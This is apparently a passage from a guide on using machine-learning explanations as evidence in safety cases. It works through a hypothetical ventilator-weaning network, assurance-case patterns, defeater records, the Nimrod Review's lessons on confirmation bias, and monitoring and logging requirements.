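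In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people rate their trust in answers with written explanations. Participants trusted wrong answers with deliberately persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations. The most convincing explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. The effect was strongest on harder tasks, in fields such as medicine and business, and among younger and less educated participants.

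None of these experiments tested safety assessors. The car experiment also excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have resisted wrong advice better, as clinicians did in the study of skin conditions.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of earlier research, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. General warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. In one study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues also warn against using satisfaction to measure appropriate reliance.

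A developer who shows written explanations to reviewers should link each factual statement to the record it came from and list the kinds of cases where the model is known to fail. The assessor can show reviewers the records first, show the explanation only after they have written down their own judgement, and log which records they open.

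## Putting the explanation into the safety case and keeping it valid

After the technical tests and the expert review, the developer has an explanation, some results and probably a few objections. To use this material in a safety case, they have to state which claim it supports and why. Ward and Habli (2020) offer a reusable argument for this in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*.

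### Ward and Habli's pattern

The pattern is a tree of claims with blanks to fill in. Its top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer first decides why anyone needs to understand the model, then argues for three supporting claims:

- *Right method.* The method gives the type of explanation that the reader needs, such as a local or a global one, and is faithful enough to the model.
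- *Right context.* The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting. A diagnostic tool may have to explain every prediction to a clinician on the ward, while a self-driving car may have to explain itself only after an incident.
- *Right format.* The audience can understand the explanation and use it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for eye disease with two networks. One turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the other uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and referral. Clinicians see the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli argue that clinicians can follow the system's logic because it resembles their own, and that the map is faithful by definition because it is a real step in the computation.

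This is true of the two-step structure, but clinicians still cannot tell how either network reached its result. The argument about format also has little support, because it relies on the map's resemblance to normal practice and not on a test of what clinicians understood.

The pattern also has a safety gap, because its three supporting claims can all be true of a dangerous network. This would happen if the weaning network relied on the patient's bay number and a faithful, prompt and readable explanation made this obvious to every consultant. Ward and Habli intend the pattern to form part of a wider safety case, so the developer has to add a claim about what the explanation revealed. Paterson and colleagues warn more generally that an argument can be dangerous to reuse if it does not suit the new system.

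### A weak claim and a strong one

A developer might write this claim in the safety case:

> The weaning network is explainable.

It is hard to imagine a result that would refute this claim, because software can compute attributions for almost any network. The claim also does not specify a hazard.

For a stronger version, suppose the developer has retrained the network without the bay number. Other inputs may still reflect ward routine more than the patient's condition. For example, the network may rely on the ventilator mode because staff switch it once they consider a patient nearly ready. If they later switched it for another reason, the network could recommend removing the tube too early. The developer could then write the following (all details and figures in this example are invented):

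> In adults ventilated for at least eight hours in Hospital A's general intensive-care unit, ward routine does not cause version 2.3 of the network to rate unready patients as ready, an error that could lead to premature extubation. Consultants reviewed Shapley rankings for 40 patients and suspected one input, the ventilator mode. Changing only the mode turned 2 of 400 "not ready" ratings (0.5%) into "ready", within the 2% limit set beforehand. The review would probably miss about 28% of similar faults, and nobody has tested the network at another hospital.

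The first sentence states the claim, and the others summarise the evidence and the remaining doubt. The argument for the claim uses Ward and Habli's three supporting claims and adds a fourth about the result.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: the rankings reveal reliance on ward routine | They exposed the planted input in 18 of 20 seeded networks, with 2 false alarms in 20 controls | The seeded networks resemble the real one | The real network spreads its reliance over several inputs, and no seeded network did |
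| Format: consultants notice the problem when a ranking shows it | They objected to 16 of 20 such rankings | They are as alert in a real review as in a test | They knew that the test contained planted faults, and miss more without a warning |
| Context: the review covered the patients at risk | It included all 20 test patients wrongly rated as ready, and 20 others chosen at random | Future patients resemble the test patients | The unit has begun to admit patients after heart surgery |
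| Result: the suspect input does not decide the ratings | Changing the mode reversed 2 of 400 ratings | The altered records describe patients who could exist | Many records now combine a mode for spontaneous breathing with no spontaneous breaths |

The figure of 28% comes from the first two rows. Consultants can notice only faults that show up in the rankings, so if the two rates are independent, the review catches about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of such faults and misses the other 28%. Each rate looks fairly high by itself, so an assessor who read the rows separately could easily overestimate how many faults the review catches. The 28% is also uncertain, because each rate comes from only 20 cases.

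The evidence in the last row is stronger. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 400 is about 0.1% to 1.8%, which is below the limit. But the objection beside this evidence is serious, because the network may behave differently on impossible patients. The developer could answer the objection by finding pairs of real patients who are similar except for the ventilator mode, and comparing their ratings.

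SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, distinguishes three ways to challenge an argument. A *rebuttal* supports the opposite conclusion. An example would be a record of a real patient whose rating changed only because of the mode. An objection *undercuts* the argument if it breaks the reasoning, as the objection about impossible patients does. It *undermines* the argument if it casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the developer made the rankings with version 2.2. New tests on version 2.3 would answer the last objection but not the other two.

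### What an assessor needs to repeat the result

In the ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, evidence means objective, demonstrable and repeatable information. A picture of a ranking does not meet this standard. The developer should supply it with:

- **The model version**, with a digital fingerprint of the network's parameters and of the code that prepares its inputs, since two different files can both carry the label "2.3".
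- **The data**, including the excluded records and the reasons for excluding them. The ventilator study left out failed extubations, for example, which an assessor would want to know.
- **The settings**, such as the baseline patient, the number of samples, the version of the explanation software and the random seed.
- **The case-selection rule**, with the date on which the developer and assessor agreed it.
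- **The failed checks**, including any explanation methods that the team tried and dropped. Without these, an assessor cannot tell whether the team chose the chart that experts liked best.
- **The dissent**, in the reviewers' own words, with their expertise and the developer's replies.

The assessor can then pick a few cases, regenerate their explanations and compare them with the originals. Because Shapley scores are usually estimates, the two sides should agree in advance how much difference is acceptable. Patient records need protection, and the ICO suggests keeping sensitive evidence in a repository open only to overseers, assessors and auditors. Other readers can have a plain summary.

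A safety case should record objections in as much detail as the evidence they challenge. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording the affected claim, the source of the objection, its assumptions, the reviewers' expertise, any disagreements, and the risk that remains after a fix. The form also includes the event that should make the team reconsider the objection. In one example, the safety argument for a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft relied on the assumption that more sensors made detection more reliable. The objection is that poorly calibrated sensors could reinforce each other's errors. The card lists a proposed fix that is not available on every airframe, and the objection remains open.

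For the weaning network, the card about impossible patients might list a new ventilator model as a reason to reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues have shown that people can fill in the form, but have not yet tested with users whether it improves decisions. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor objections and leaves out the serious ones.

### Safety cases that confirm what everyone already believes

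*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan, describes the standard example of a safety case written to confirm a conclusion already reached. All 14 people on board died after leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. But those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

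Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how this happened. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the original manufacturers. The people who operated and maintained the aircraft at its base took no part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper solution.

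When a network scores well in tests, its team can easily assume that the network is safe anyway and treat the explanation as one more document to produce. Haddon-Cave also warns that complex, coloured argument diagrams can make their authors and readers overconfident. Heatmaps probably carry the same risk.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but wants to rename them "risk cases", keep them short and give front-line staff a major role in writing them. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). But Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that a November 2025 review of British nuclear regulation again found a preoccupation with paperwork at the expense of real safety.

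To counter bias, SCSC recommends that a safety case set out both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system. Nancy Leveson had proposed that certifiers try to show that a system is unsafe, but SCSC thinks that doing only this could replace one bias with the opposite one. It considers a safety case successful if it shows that a claim is not yet true, because decision-makers need to know this. It also suggests that authors ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", since the second question mostly attracts people who agree.

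Nobody seems to have measured how well this works. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), themselves safety-case researchers, accept the criticism about confirmation bias as credible and note that the effectiveness of most safety activities is very hard to measure. SCSC acknowledges that there are few public examples of its approach in real use. But writing down the case against a system takes little time compared with the years that teams can spend arguing for it.

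### Who should challenge the argument

SCSC expects authors to challenge their own argument first, but notes that people find it hard to criticise their own thinking alone. Independent auditors, customers, users and regulators can add challenges later. For the weaning network, the most useful challengers would have different kinds of knowledge. A machine-learning specialist from outside the project could look for faults that the explanation method would miss. An intensive-care nurse may know that staff switch the ventilator mode for reasons that never appear in the records. The Nimrod safety case lacked this kind of practical knowledge.

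The person who makes the final decision may also overestimate how well they understand the case. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) attributes this to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. Bloomfield expects AI-written safety documents to make the problem worse, because a reviewer can mistake fluent text for understanding.

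*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks decision-makers to write a personal statement of what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gap matters. An assessor can test the statement by asking the person to explain the argument, reason from it, challenge it, revise it, and predict what would happen in a new situation. A hospital manager might write: "I do not understand how the seeded networks were trained. This matters, because the estimate that we miss 28% of faults depends on it." The manager should get an answer before signing. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

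### Rechecking after a change

An explanation of version 2.3 is not evidence about version 2.4, so the developer should regenerate the rankings after each update, both for the original 40 patients and for any whom the new version wrongly rates as ready. The developer should also repeat the faithfulness tests and the test that changes the ventilator mode. Suppose version 2.4 has the same test accuracy as version 2.3, but changing the mode now reverses 30 of 400 ratings. That is 7.5%, well above the limit, so the claim is false for version 2.4.

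If the new rankings raise a new suspicion, the consultants need to review them. If the developer has changed the type of network or the explanation method, the seeded tests need repeating too, because the old detection rate may no longer apply. Paterson and colleagues describe safety assurance as a loop in which a result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. People who have spent years on a safety case may resist going back. SCSC warns of conservatism bias, in which they dismiss new evidence against the case, such as a growing number of failures in service.

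The network can also become unsafe without any update. EASA wants systems to monitor both the range and the distribution of their inputs. In the weaning example, a new hospital policy might raise the share of patients on one ventilator mode from 20% to 60%. Every reading would still be within its permitted range, so a monitor that checked only ranges would give no warning. But the change would cast doubt on the assumption that future patients resemble the test patients, and the developer should reopen that part of the argument. EASA also expects systems to monitor their outputs and confidence, and to record all monitoring results.

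### Recording enough to explain an incident

Under objective EXP-09, EASA expects an applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user. The operator uses these data to monitor whether daily use is safe, the developer to look for departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents.

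Under EASA's suggested means of compliance, recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. The data should let an investigator reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. On an aircraft, the memory should survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power. Investigators also need the tools and documentation to convert the data into human-readable form. The system can record the data itself, but EASA often prefers a separate recorder.

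A hospital could adapt most of this for the weaning network. For each prediction, it would store the 25 inputs, the output, the time, the model version and the explanation shown on the screen. It would also record whether the clinician opened the explanation and what they did next. It should store the explanation itself because recalculating it later may give slightly different scores, and an investigator needs to know what the clinician saw.

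The developer must also keep every version of the network that has advised on patients, along with the software that prepared its inputs. If a patient needed the tube put back after version 2.3 had rated them as ready, an investigator could run that version again, change the ventilator mode in its input and see whether the rating depended on it. If the developer had kept only version 2.4, the investigator could find out how that version would have rated the patient, but not why version 2.3 had rated them as ready.
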